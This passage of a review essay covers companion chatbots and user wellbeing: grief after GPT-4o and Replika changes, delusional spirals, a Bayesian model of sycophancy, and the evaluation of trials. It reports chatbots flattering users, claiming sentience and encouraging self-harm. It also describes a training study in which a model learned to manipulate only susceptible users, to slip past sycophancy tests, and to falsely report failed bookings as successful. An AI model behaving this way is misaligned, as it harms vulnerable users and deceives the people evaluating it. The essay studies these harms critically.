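| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

Sadness and anger about loss also rose on both forums. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else", although Replika users could still talk to their companions.

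The share of negative posts rose by 25 percentage points for Replika and 13 for ChatGPT, which fits Replika's focus on intimate relationships. But OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance, while Luka gave no warning, so the lack of notice may explain some of the difference. Comparisons within each forum avoid this problem. De Freitas notes in his review that, on both forums, users who wrote of the chatbot as someone they were attached to were more likely to show signs of poor mental health and to want the old version back.

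These percentages count posts, and one upset user can write many. An earlier Harvard working paper, summarised in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, found that the share of Replika forum posts related to mental health rose fivefold after the change, but only from 0.13% to 0.65%. De Freitas also notes that the research measures language, not diagnoses, and he expects Reddit users to react more strongly than the average person.

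The same team asked Replika users how they would feel about losing their companion, a pet, or a favourite app, brand, car or other product. Users expected to be about as disappointed by losing the other products as by losing the companion, but they expected to mourn the companion more than anything except the pet. This suggests that the reaction is closer to grief than to annoyance at a worse product.

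Removing a feature may not weaken users' attachment to their companion. PsyPost describes a small study of Replika users, mostly men, in which many blamed the developers and saw their companion as a fellow victim. Some felt they had to stand by it, and the experience seemed to strengthen their bond.

### GPT-4o from 2025 to 2026

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025, and most users lost access to the old model. GPT-5 was reportedly colder and less sycophantic. OpenAI also presented it as better than GPT-4o at reducing unhealthy emotional reliance, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Within days, users' protests led OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back as an option for paying customers.

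Users who could still select GPT-4o were not guaranteed to keep talking to it. In September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. A user could therefore lose GPT-4o when she most wanted its comfort.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that users could now adjust the warmth and enthusiasm of newer models. Among 100 million users, 0.1% is 100,000 people, and those who had stayed with an old model for six months were probably among the most attached. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface. However, Wu notes that four days later OpenAI also removed the version there that was updated to match ChatGPT's, and that the newest fixed version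 left dated from November 2024.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language #keep4o posts from the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another wished for a chance to say goodbye. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes similar reactions in Japanese, including one from someone who had cried all morning.

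Lai also examined why grief turned into protest. Of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% made claims about users' rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. Mentioning a lost choice was not clearly linked to language about grief or betrayal. Giving users more choice might therefore calm a protest without making the loss hurt less. The evidence for this is thin, because the posts came from only 381 accounts and complaints about being "forced" already resemble claims about rights.

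Wu followed the same hashtag until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Among those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or the continuity of a relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Only 11% cited personalised support or a shared history, so people seem to have missed the model's manner more than its memory of them. A language model sorted the posts, and Wu's checks on its accuracy are still preliminary.

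Users called the newer models cold and soulless, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested successive GPT models and concluded that their empathy had not changed. If so, a setting for warmth could not bring the old companion back, because users were missing something else, perhaps its familiar phrasing or how readily it role-played. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on interviews, a survey and Reddit discussions, describes some users trying to restore their companion after an update by writing new instructions or moving it to another service.

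### When the service closes

The companion app Soulmate closed in September 2023 after giving users about a week's warning (Al-Sibai, *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI “Soulmate” App Suddenly Shuts Down*). Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, surveyed about 60 users around that time. Syracuse University reports that a few were merely disappointed and others were deeply distraught. Many described the closure as a death.

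Their beliefs about the companion affected how they coped. In Lai's summary of the study, people who thought of it as a persona that could move to another service tried to recreate it there, while those who thought it was bound to the app mourned it as dead. The users Banks spoke to grieved even though, as she told Scientific American, they knew the chatbot was not a real person. She recruited people from an online forum during the closure, so the survey cannot show how common such grief was or how long it lasted.

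Two much larger Chinese services, Doubao and Qwen, removed their custom characters in July 2026, as new rules on humanlike AI took effect. They announced the closures less than two weeks ahead. ChinaTechNews' *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026) reports that Qwen users would lose their characters' settings and past conversations. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports that Doubao let users view and export their settings and conversations until 15 October and offered to move characters to its sister app, Maoxiang.

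The transferred characters often disappointed people. In Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*, one user gave up on Maoxiang because it showed advertisements and the character kept slipping out of its role. Another, a postgraduate called Li, had saved screenshots of her daily chats and built similar characters on other platforms, but none felt right. Even with an export of the old conversations, a different model may not talk the same way.

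### Ways of making a change

In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared 30 changes and closures on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. They measured daily signs of distress in Reddit posts and used earlier trends and unrelated forums to estimate what people would have written without the change or closure. Anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal language all rose immediately afterwards.

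Do and colleagues rated each event on four risks: how far it broke the relationship, how vulnerable the users were, how poorly the company communicated and how little help it gave with the transition. Reactions were worse on several measures when the change broke more of the relationship or the company gave less help. The researchers do not single out poor communication in the same way, which may mean that notice achieves little without practical help, or that 30 events are too few to tell.

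The researchers' average probably overstates the effect of an ordinary update, because they included only events that cut off all access or had already provoked a documented negative reaction. The comparisons between events are more useful, but companies did not choose their methods at random. A company going bankrupt, for example, may offer less help and also have more worried users.

In an experiment reported in *No Time to Say Goodbye*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared ending an immersive AI interaction suddenly with warning people first. The warning reduced feelings of loss, more so among people who felt a strong bond with the AI (*d* = −1.55) than among the rest (*d* = −0.81). These are very large effects, but a warning before an experimental session ends is very different from notice that a companion of several years will disappear.

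The table compares notice with other methods.

| Method | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Two weeks for GPT-4o's withdrawal, none for Replika's change | Reduced feelings of loss in the experiment by Kim and colleagues |
| Gradual steps | Character.AI limited under-18s to two hours a day, then ended open-ended chat | Some young users were still distressed; no comparison with an abrupt ban |
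| Keeping the old version | GPT-4o remained an option for six months | Protests resumed when it was withdrawn; no controlled test |
| Export or transfer of memories | Doubao's export period and move to Maoxiang | Individual accounts, mostly disappointed |
| A planned farewell | None on a major companion platform | Prototypes only |

Psychiatric Times (2026) describes young Character.AI users panicking about losing the only "person" who listened to them. GPT-4o's withdrawal likewise shows that notice does not prevent protest. Posts peaked around February 2026, despite two weeks' warning. By then the movement had had months to organise and the loss was final, so a sudden withdrawal might have caused an even stronger reaction.

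Keeping an old version can also prolong hope. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) is a close reading of about 800 Reddit posts about companions that had changed or ended. Users who thought a change was reversible often kept trying to repair the companion. One repeatedly loaded old conversations into a chatbot, knowing that "she will glitch, and die again". Users who saw the loss as final tended to look back on the relationship and move on, as did those who had chosen to end it themselves. These users may already have been less attached or more ready to leave, so we cannot conclude from the posts that finality helped them.

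Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest building endings into the product. In one of their designs, the companion proposes a farewell and reviews what the user has learned about dealing with other people. Users have not yet tested these designs, and someone who wants the companion to stay could find the farewell insulting.

Developers could also lower a setting gradually, for example by reducing a steering vector's λ slightly each week instead of making a warm companion cool overnight. This might give users time to adjust, but if the company did not tell them about the change, they might spend months wondering what was wrong and trying to fix it. No trial has compared gradual and sudden reductions among people who already had a companion.

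### Leaving a harmful setting in place or removing it

Chen, a Doubao user interviewed by Sixth Tone, had modelled a character on her ex-boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She described her use as an addiction that made her cling to the past. When the service closed, she was overcome by grief, joined a users' rights group and paid to recreate the character elsewhere. Removing the character caused her acute distress and did not end a habit she recognised as harmful, though leaving it in place would have prolonged that habit.

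Changing a companion becomes harder the longer a developer waits, because existing users have more time to grow attached and new users start to form attachments too. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 within days, when few people could have become attached to it. When the company replaced GPT-4o itself that August, some people had been talking to the model for over a year.

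The case for changing a companion slowly is strongest for users with little other support. Another Doubao user, who had few friends at school, said the character had acted as her psychologist late at night, and removing it did not give her a friend or therapist in its place. The rise in suicidal language that Do and colleagues found is also a reason to have human help available on the day of a change, though we cannot tell from forum posts how many people were in danger.

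Users' distress after a change does not show whether the earlier setting was harmful, because people grieve for good relationships and also suffer when they give up a damaging habit. A company could therefore mistake protests for proof that its product was good for people, especially if the protesters pay for it. De Freitas points out that even a beneficial attachment leaves users exposed to whatever the company does next.

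How users are doing months later matters more, but the studies of Replika and GPT-4o do not follow individuals for that long. The ChatGPT users who became less lonely during two weeks without AI assistants had mostly used the assistants for productivity and knew they could return to them. People who permanently lose a companion chatbot may also become less lonely, or they may replace it with a product with weaker safeguards.

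The right pace also depends on the harm. If a companion encourages self-harm, a user could die during a few weeks' notice, so the developer should stop that behaviour at once and keep the rest of the character as steady as possible. For a milder problem, such as too much flattery, the developer could reduce it immediately for new users and over several weeks for existing ones. Companies often release updates to some users before others, so they could randomly assign existing users to a sudden or a gradual change and check on both groups six months later.

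## Why average results say little about vulnerable users

An average effect close to zero can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose a chatbot had no effect on 99 out of 100 users but lowered the other user's wellbeing by two standard deviations, enough to take someone from the middle of the range to the bottom 3%. The average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations. The UK trial by Kirk and colleagues found no average effect of warmth on emotional health, but its margin of error was 0.05, so it could easily have missed a fall of that size.

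The most striking reports of such harm describe delusional spirals, in which someone grows more confident in a false belief over a long exchange with a chatbot. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He followed the chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and cut ties with his family. By February 2026, when the paper appeared, the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by chatbots, had documented almost 300 cases of such spirals. Others had linked serious spirals to at least 14 deaths.

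### How user and chatbot may reinforce each other

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) offer a theory of how these spirals develop in *Technological folie à deux*, named after the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. In their account, a user voices a suspicion and the chatbot agrees, which makes the user more confident. The user's next message reflects that confidence and draws a stronger reply.

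On this theory, the user becomes surer of the suspicion and, at the same time, surer that the chatbot is a knowledgeable friend, which makes its agreement more persuasive. If the user then sees less of other people, fewer of them get the chance to disagree.

To test the idea, Dohnány's team simulated 300 ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with a set level of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six characters, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. Because no person took part, the simulation provides some evidence about how GPT-4o-mini responds to paranoid messages but very little about people. The team calls many aspects of its proposal speculative and says nobody knows how common such loops are.

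In *folie à deux*, a person with a psychotic illness passes a delusion to someone close to them. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects to the comparison with chatbots because a chatbot has no illness to pass on. This is more an objection to the name than to the theory, which requires only that the chatbot's replies follow the user's beliefs and then strengthen them.

### A Bayesian model of the loop

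Chandra's team built a mathematical model to test whether sycophancy could cause a spiral even in someone who reasons perfectly. The user in the model follows Bayes' rule, which gives how much a piece of evidence should change a belief.

The paper's own example is vaccine safety, but the forgotten birthday works as well. Suppose the sister does care about the user, who starts out thinking it equally likely that she does or doesn't. Each round of conversation has four steps:

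1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that her sister doesn't care, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks at two facts, such as whether the sister rang last week and whether she asked about a job interview. Each fact points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot mentions one fact. With probability π, it gives a sycophantic reply, choosing whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated and inventing it if necessary. Otherwise, it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
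4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

In the basic version, she assumes that the chatbot is impartial. A fact that counts against her sister has a probability of 3/5 if the sister doesn't care and 2/5 if she does, so hearing it changes the odds that she doesn't care as follows:

new odds = old odds × (3/5 ÷ 2/5) = old odds × 1.5

A fact in the sister's favour divides the odds by 1.5. A user who starts from even odds and hears *n* more facts against her sister than for her therefore has odds of 1.5ⁿ to 1. The researchers count a spiral as catastrophic if confidence in the false belief reaches 99% (odds of 99 to 1) within 100 rounds. Eleven more facts against the sister than for her give odds of about 86 to 1, and twelve more give about 130 to 1, just past the threshold.

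An impartial chatbot (π = 0) rarely brings her to that point, because three in five facts favour the sister. The chance that facts against the sister ever outnumber those favouring her by twelve is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%.

A sycophantic chatbot makes this more likely because its replies depend on what she says. If she happens to voice the suspicion first, a confirming reply raises her confidence from 50% to 60%, which makes her more likely to voice it again and receive another confirmation. If she had begun by defending her sister, the same process would have pushed her towards the truth. When every reply is sycophantic (π = 1), half of all users end up certain of the false belief.

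Chandra's team ran 10,000 simulated conversations at each of 11 values of π. Even at π = 0.1, catastrophic spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. They were also more common than with a chatbot that invented facts at random. False information therefore causes some of the harm by itself, and fitting it to the user's opinion adds to it. As a rough guide to real systems, the paper cites an estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 for π in leading models.

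The researchers then tried two remedies, separately and together. One was to make the chatbot truthful, so that it could choose which fact to mention but not invent any. The other was to tell the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic, leaving her to work out how often.

| Chatbot | User | Catastrophic spirals |
|---|---|---|
| Can invent facts | Assumes it is impartial | Rise with π, reaching 50% |
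| Truthful but selective | Assumes it is impartial | Fewer, but still rise with π |
| Can invent facts | Knows it may be sycophantic | Far fewer; above the impartial level when π is 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Truthful but selective | Knows it may be sycophantic | Fewer than for users who assume impartiality; above the impartial level when π is 0.2 or more |

To see why truthfulness isn't enough, take a chatbot that always selects (π = 1). When the user says that her sister doesn't care, it needs only one of its two facts to support her. The chance of having one is 1 − (3/5)², or 64%, compared with the 40% chance that a fact chosen at random would support her. When she says that her sister does care, the chatbot gives her a fact against the sister only if both facts point that way, which has a probability of (2/5)², or 16%. If *p* is her confidence in the false belief, the two cases combine to give:

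chance of hearing a fact against her sister = 0.64*p* + 0.16(1 − *p*)

This exceeds one half once *p* passes about 71%. Three net confirmations raise *p* to 77%, and from there a chatbot that never says anything false will, on average, make her more wrong.

Warning the user helps because she can notice that the replies keep agreeing with her and give them less weight. This works best against the most sycophantic chatbots, and spirals become less common again once π reaches 0.6. A chatbot that flatters only some of the time is harder to detect, and its other replies are informative, so she has reason to keep listening. Sycophancy is also harder to detect when the chatbot selects true facts than when it invents them, so the truthful chatbot misled warned users more often than the inventive one.

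The remaining risk for a warned user is small. If she understands the chatbot's strategy and starts from even odds, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the false belief is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the values of π she considers possible. But a small risk still affects many people when a product has a billion users, and real users may not reason this well. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, both continued to spiral after they came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them.

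The model does not include wellbeing or most of what makes a chatbot a companion. Its user has no feelings about the chatbot, doesn't lose sleep or withdraw from friends, and cannot consult a friend or newspaper. The chatbot also draws new facts in each round, whereas a real one may repeat a single argument in different words.

Its users all start with the same belief and reason in the same way, so none is more vulnerable than another, and luck decides which of them spiral. Real differences between users could change how many net confirmations it takes. A user who began only 1% suspicious of her sister would need 23, compared with 12 for someone who started from even odds. Someone who started from even odds but gave every fact twice its proper weight, multiplying the odds by 1.5² each time, would need only six.

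### Chat logs from 19 people

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined what chatbots said in real cases, using logs from 19 people that contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Some of these people answered a survey that the team advertised on a private social media site, in public announcements and by word of mouth. Others came through the Human Line Project, and journalists referred a few whose stories they had investigated. The team left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions.

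The researchers defined 28 kinds of message and had a Gemini 3 model label the logs. In a sample of 560 messages, its labels matched the majority view of three human raters 77.9% of the time. Two researchers also read every message the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and kept 69 of the suicidal flags and 82 of the violent ones.

| What the chatbot did | How often |
|---|---|
| Gave the user or the conversation grand significance | 37.5% of its messages |
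| Restated what the user had said | 36.3% of its messages |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% of its messages |
| Said that other people admired the user | 3.6% of its messages |
| Discouraged self-harm or pointed to help | 56.4% of the times a user expressed suicidal thoughts |
| Encouraged or facilitated self-harm | 9.9% of the times a user expressed suicidal thoughts |
| Discouraged violence | 16.7% of the times a user expressed violent thoughts |

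The paper gives inconsistent figures for some of its most alarming results. It reports in one place that the chatbots encouraged violence after 17% of violent messages and in another that they did so after a third. It also puts the share of chatbot messages with signs of sycophancy at both over 70% and over 80%. Both sycophancy figures include messages that only restate what the user said, which a good listener also does. The share of messages that gave the user's ideas grand significance is better evidence of sycophancy.

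When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within its next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. The romance may have kept people talking, or people already absorbed in the conversation may have been more likely to turn romantic.

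None of these percentages measures users' risk of harm, because the researchers chose people who had been harmed. The sample also has no comparison group. If chatbots tell contented users that their ideas are momentous just as often, such praise does not distinguish dangerous conversations from harmless ones. The logs come from people who were able and willing to share them, or whose families were. Moore and colleagues warn against using their labels to identify delusional conversations, since many of the labelled behaviours also occur in ordinary ones. At least ten of the 19 people had mostly used GPT-4o, so the results may not apply to newer models.

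The logs can show the order of events, which matters because some researchers suspect that the users would have become deluded whatever the chatbot said. Radio and television have long supplied material for delusions without necessarily causing them.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used the same 19 people's logs to test for a feedback loop between user and chatbot. A statistical model in which each influences the other fitted the logs far better than one in which the chatbot has no influence on the user. A delusional message from the user had a strong effect on the chatbot, but this effect halved in less than half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user started at less than a quarter of that strength and lasted nearly twice as long. Each side's influence on its own later messages lasted longest, with a half-life of about two and a half turns, and the chatbot's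 influence on itself was on average the largest of all.

If this is right, users tend to start delusional passages, which chatbots then tend to prolong. Beginning a new conversation might help, because the chatbot would no longer have its earlier messages to build on, unless its memory brought them back.

But the analysis establishes timing rather than cause, as Mehta and colleagues acknowledge. A shared topic could keep both the user and the chatbot making delusional statements without either influencing the other. The labelling may also exaggerate the links. The software labelled each message using the three preceding messages as context, so a delusional message could have made it more likely to label the next one delusional. An experiment that varied the chatbot's replies to people in this state would settle whether those replies have an effect, but it would be unethical.

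### Who is more exposed, and who is more affected

One group of users can suffer more than another because its members use chatbots more or for riskier purposes, or because the same use affects them more. In studies of isolated people, the evidence is stronger for heavier or riskier use than for greater sensitivity to the same use.

In their survey of Character.AI users, Zhang and colleagues found that people with fewer close friends and relatives disclosed more to chatbots and were more likely to use them mainly for companionship. The most revealing conversations were largely about emotional distress (60.8%), suicidal thoughts (18.0%) and substance use (17.5%). One user recalled foster parents calling them "bad" and asked whether the chatbot could be a "pretend parent".

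Across the whole sample, people who used chatbots more intensively reported higher wellbeing (a coefficient of 0.27), but those who used them mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing (−0.48). The association between companionship use and wellbeing was more negative among people who disclosed more. Its coefficient was −0.28 at an average level of disclosure, about −0.66 at one standard deviation above average, and slightly positive at one standard deviation below.

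This pattern appeared only when the researchers grouped people by their stated main reason for using chatbots. When they grouped people by how they described their relationship with the chatbot, disclosure made no significant difference. The direction of cause is also unknown, since someone in distress has more to disclose. After the study appeared in Nature Human Behaviour, Stanford University (2026) quoted Diyi Yang, one of the researchers, as saying that in many cases people "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI", but the survey could not establish this.

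Companionship use was associated with lower wellbeing, and this link was no stronger for people with small social networks (0.07, *p* = 0.51). Further tests were more consistent with there being no meaningful difference than with the study being too small to find one.

This is consistent with the sycophancy trials by Ibrahim and colleagues, which found no stronger effect among people with weaker social ties, because a trial gives everyone about the same amount of use. In the three-week trial, isolated and sociable people each had 12 conversations, although outside it an isolated person might have had 12 in a day. Fixing the amount of use removes a difference that may account for much of the extra harm to isolated people. Even if each conversation affects everyone equally, people who have ten times as many may be affected much more.

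Other traits may affect both exposure and susceptibility. *I am here for you* (2025) reports that chatbots with a relational style appeal especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents. De Freitas notes that in Guingrich and Graziano's three-week Replika trial, people who wanted social connection saw the chatbot as more humanlike, and this perception was associated with larger reported effects on their relationships. The trial also found that the control group's word games were more habit-forming than the companion, so vulnerability to a companion is not the same as vulnerability to any habit.

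People with mental illness may react more strongly to the same messages, for reasons that depend on their condition. Dohnány's team point out that people with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. People with social anxiety may prefer a chatbot because it cannot reject them, and so miss conversations in which someone might question their fears. The team also suggest that autistic people may be more inclined to see a chatbot as humanlike. These are predictions from research on each condition, and no trial has tested them with companion chatbots.

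Clinical reports also suggest a risk to vulnerable users, but they cannot show how large it is. Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse* describes 12 psychiatric inpatients whose severe psychotic symptoms followed obsessive chatbot use. Many already had risk factors such as mental illness, drug use, pregnancy or infection. Their psychiatrist, Sakata, thinks AI is "accelerating and intensifying" psychosis, not causing it. Neuroscience News' *Chatbots Can Worsen Delusions and Mania* reports that researchers who screened the health records of over 54,000 patients concluded that chatbots' validation can entrench delusions. Clinicians can record a chatbot's role only if they learn of it, and some patients may have turned to a chatbot because they were already becoming ill.

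Screening out people with a diagnosis would not protect everyone, as the case of Torres suggests. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* points out that in most published cases nobody knows what condition, if any, the person had. People also become vulnerable temporarily, after a bereavement, a bad reaction to a drug or a few nights without sleep, which a sign-up questionnaire would miss.

### Training that singles out susceptible users

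Some people have reacted worse than others to chatbots that treat everyone alike, but training can also produce a chatbot that treats susceptible people worse. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

In one of their settings, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, stealing or hurting someone. A small group approved when the chatbot encouraged them, while the others approved of sound advice. Each conversation began with some background on the user, which suggested that those in the small group were gullible and depended too much on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. The researchers collected ratings, trained Llama 3 8B to produce more of what users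 had liked and less of what they had disliked, and repeated the cycle.

Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and behave properly with everyone else. When two messages were almost identical except for the description of the user's character, it answered one responsibly and the other harmfully. This happened even when the description didn't call the user gullible, because the model could learn from other cues.

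This follows from the ratings, since a model that cannot tell users apart would lose the approval of 98 people if it encouraged drug use to please two. If it can tell them apart, it can encourage only those two and please all 100. On a commercial service, memory and personalisation could make this possible by giving the model information about each user.

Public tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original on these tests, which did not contain the cues that triggered the harmful replies. Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a reliable check either, because in a version with 10% susceptible users, it almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing.

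Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's test scores, which could give a developer false confidence. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In another setting, where the chatbot's attempts to book tickets failed, this filter stopped it from falsely claiming the booking had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

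The experiments show that this can happen, but they don't show that it has happened in a commercial product. The users were simulated, and the researchers decided what those users would reward. Real people give fewer ratings and less obvious cues. The models were small by today's standards, though similar harmful behaviour appeared in larger ones, up to Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters.

Five months after the paper appeared, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. The company published no results for different kinds of user, so outsiders cannot tell whether susceptible people got worse replies than others. The sycophancy tests it promised afterwards would catch general flattery but could miss a model that flatters only when it detects dependence. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that all 14 models they tested agreed more when given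 the user's own profile. They did not examine whether training on ratings had caused this, or whether it was worse for vulnerable people.

Dohnány's team recommend testing chatbots on simulated patients and giving them safeguards that adjust to signs of vulnerability. Such safeguards depend on recognising vulnerable users, the same ability that allowed the model to target them. Whether this ability protects or harms people depends on what the developer rewards. A developer could check for targeting by comparing replies to pairs of messages that differ only in signs of vulnerability, but would have to guess which signs the model had learned to use.

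## How effects on wellbeing are measured, and where the methods fail

Researchers look for harm to chatbot users mainly by running trials, surveying the same people repeatedly, searching what users have written, and testing chatbots on simulated users. A trial gives the best evidence of what a setting causes, but its results can depend on how researchers analyse the data. For example, the main finding of a large trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI changed between versions of the paper.

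### The MIT and OpenAI trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or no set topic. The 981 people who finished made up nine groups of about 109. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use (signs of compulsive or unhealthy use).

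The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, though these benefits faded with heavy use. One analysis in that version, which followed people from week to week, found no effect of voice. The revised abstract reports no significant effect of any condition.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) found the original benefit after controlling for how long people used the versions it compared. This adjustment may not make the comparison fair, because people chose how long to talk and the version they had may have influenced that choice. Among the tenth of users who talked the most, the most common combination was the expressive voice with no set topic.

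Suppose ordinary people enjoy the expressive voice enough to use it for 15 minutes a day, while only very lonely people type for that long. If researchers compare people who all spent 15 minutes, the voice users will be less lonely on average even if voice has no effect. Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text avoids this problem, because the groups were assigned at random. This bias may not be why the benefit disappeared, but it is a good reason to distrust the first analysis.

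The trial could have missed a difference, so the revised result doesn't show that an expressive voice is harmless. People assigned to a voice could also type. The text chatbot's replies showed more signs of emotional behaviour than those of either voice, according to automated labels, so comparing text with the expressive voice did not simply compare low expressiveness with high. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after a week, when the chatbot could already have affected both.

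Only 39% of the 2,539 recruits finished, and anyone whom the chatbot upset may have been more likely to drop out. Dropout is more likely to bias the results when one group loses more people than another. In one experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 23% of the chatbot group dropped out, compared with 14% of the control group. The researchers tried to correct for this by matching people in the two groups on demographics such as age, but matching cannot correct for a difference nobody recorded, such as how much people disliked the chatbot.

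### Time spent with a chatbot

Phang and colleagues report that people who used the chatbot for longer ended the month lonelier and socialised less. The heaviest users also became more dependent on it. The researchers did not randomly assign how long people used the chatbot, so longer use may have made people lonelier, loneliness may have made them use it more, or something else may have caused both.

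The first version estimated the link with an equation that, apart from terms for age, sex and the assigned condition, looks like this:

final loneliness = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × initial loneliness + *b*₂ × daily use

A positive *b*₂ means that heavier users ended up lonelier than lighter users who had started with the same score. Critics of the trial replied that lonely people may have used the chatbot more. They imagined a heavy user who starts at 32, the top of the loneliness scale, and improves to 22. He is still lonelier than most people at the end, so they argued that the equation would link his heavy use to a high score and not account for his improvement.

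That example is mistaken. The equation already predicts that people who start lonely will end lonely (*b*₁ was 0.877), so a fall from 32 to 22 would count in the chatbot's favour. But the critics' wider point still holds. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more, and adjusting for a first-day questionnaire cannot correct for that. A short questionnaire also measures initial loneliness imperfectly, so *b*₂ can include some of the original difference between heavy and light users.

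The critics add that people used the chatbot for an average of only 5.32 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28. They doubt that so little conversation could make anyone noticeably lonelier. Because use was so light, the trial also provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours each day.

In the experiment with uneven dropout, by contrast, people who sent more messages had a slightly larger fall in loneliness (*p* = 0.046). People who were enjoying the chat may have written more, so this result doesn't show that longer conversations relieve loneliness either. To measure the effect of time spent chatting, researchers would have to vary it, for instance by randomly giving some users a daily limit. The trial in which ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for two weeks comes close, but most of them had used AI for productivity.

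### Following people for a year

Repeated surveys can at least show which change came first. 404 Media reports on a study in which more than 2,000 people took a survey every three months for a year. People who reported more chatbot use tended to be lonelier later, and lonelier people tended to use chatbots more later. Dunigan Folk, one of the researchers, said the two effects were small and about the same size.

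This is better evidence than a survey that measures everything at once. It suggests that the link between use and loneliness does not come only from lonely people seeking out chatbots. But the order of events does not establish a cause. Someone who moves to a new city in January might use a chatbot more by March and feel lonelier by June, once the novelty of the city has worn off. The move would have caused both changes.

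For this reason, Folk declined to call the pattern a "spiral", though he thinks it suggests a feedback loop. He compared chatbots to junk food, which people enjoy but which doesn't nourish them. The survey covered chatbot use in general, so it cannot show whether a less sycophantic or less expressive chatbot would weaken the link.

### What the chatbot is compared with

Whether a chatbot relieves loneliness depends on what else people could have been doing. *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of "Sam", a chatbot designed to offer consistent support. Students exchanged eight to ten messages a day with either Sam or a fellow student. According to UBC News, the researchers had thought the two might help equally.

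The same result can be accurately described in different ways, depending on the comparison group. In a two-week trial, loneliness fell by about 2% among students who used the chatbot Sam. Without the other groups, a company could have reported a small improvement. But loneliness also fell by about 2% among students who wrote one sentence a day in a journal, so Sam apparently added nothing by comparison. It fell by 9% among those who texted another student, which makes Sam look like the worse option.

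Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial were less lonely after a month than at the start. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether chatbots caused the improvement.

| What people used | Comparison | Difference in loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| Expressive voice, in the trial by Fang and colleagues | Text or a neutral voice | None detected in the revised analysis |
| Replika, in the trial by Guingrich and Graziano | Word games | None detected |
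| Sam, in the trial by Li and colleagues | A one-sentence journal | None detected |
| Sam, in the same trial | A fellow student | Fell less with Sam |
| AI assistants, in the trial by Kraut and Yang | Two weeks without them | Lower without the assistants |

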